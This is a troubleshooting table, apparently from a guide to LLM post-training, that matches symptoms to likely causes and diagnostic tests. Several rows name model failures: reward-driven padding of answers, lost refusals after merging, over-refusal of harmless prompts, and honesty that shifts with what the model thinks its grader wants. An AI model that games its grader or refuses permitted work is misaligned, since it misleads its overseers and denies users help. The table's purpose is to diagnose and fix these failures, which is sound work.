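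| Answers become longer or fill up with lists | Reward model, amplified by reinforcement learning | Rewrite answers to change only length or format, and see whether the reward changes |
| Translation, reading or another older skill declines | SFT or preference training | Test the checkpoints on either side of each stage, then rerun the suspected stage with different data |
| One specialist's skill is weak after a merge | Merging | Test that specialist alone in the same number format, then leave out the others one at a time |
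| A merged model scores below its starting model | Merging, or a changed answer format | Grade a sample of answers by hand, then merge again with smaller coefficients |
| A merged model answers harmful requests | A specialist that lost its refusals | Test every parent's refusals, then merge without the suspect |
| The model refuses harmless requests | Safety training, or a merge that one long task vector dominates | Use harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, then reduce the safety specialist's weight |
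| First-try accuracy rises, but fewer problems are solved in 64 tries | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Count different correct answers at each checkpoint, then rerun without the stage |
| Stories or opinions become nearly identical | SFT on answers from few sources, then DPO | Compare each stage with the pretrained model, then retrain on more varied answers |
| Honesty depends on what the model thinks its grader wants | Reinforcement learning | Give two copies opposite beliefs about the grader, at an early and a late checkpoint |
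| A gain disappears when the developer repeats the run | None, because it was probably noise | Train each pipeline with several seeds and compare the averages |
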